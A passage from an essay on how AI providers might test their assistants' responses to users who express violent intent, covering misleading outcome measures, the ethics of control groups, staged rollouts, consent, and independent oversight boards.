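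Some easy measures aren't defensible. A user's satisfaction is a poor guide when he would be satisfied by getting a woman's address. The number of referrals rises with false alarms as well as real cases. A user who types "Thanks, I feel calmer" may just want to end the conversation.

### The ethics of a control group

Without a control group, the provider may never find out whether a new response works, which is the problem with the reThink trial on Pornhub. Using one sounds callous when the subject is violence, because researchers would deliberately give some users a response they expect to be worse. But companies already experiment on users when they change their assistants' behaviour for everyone every few months, and with no control group they have no way of learning from those changes.

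In a trial, the assistant can refuse requests from both groups and ask only one group what happened, so the control group still has some protection. It would be wrong to give the control group instructions for an attack, or to withhold a response that good evidence already supports. If anyone in either group seems about to hurt somebody, the trial should stop for that person, and the assistant should do whatever the provider thinks best in an emergency.

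A provider that already plans to introduce a new response can do so in stages, choosing at random which users get it first. Everyone gets it within a few weeks, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This suits frequent outcomes such as repeated requests, but leaves too little time to study rare ones.

It is hard to get consent for a trial of responses to violent users. In 2014, Facebook's researchers reported that they had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether it affected their mood, and many people were angry that the company hadn't asked those users first. A provider can't very well ask someone who is describing plans for violence to join a study of violent users. It can ask all users in advance whether they will take part in safety research, let them decline without penalty, and explain afterwards what it tested. Those who agree may be less dangerous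 than those who don't, which would limit what the trial could show.

The potential victims can't consent either, since nobody knows who they are, and they have the most to lose if a response backfires. An independent board should therefore approve the trial, watch the results as they come in and have the power to stop it. At least one member should be someone who has been stalked or attacked, because that person may see problems with a safeguard that a researcher would consider adequate.
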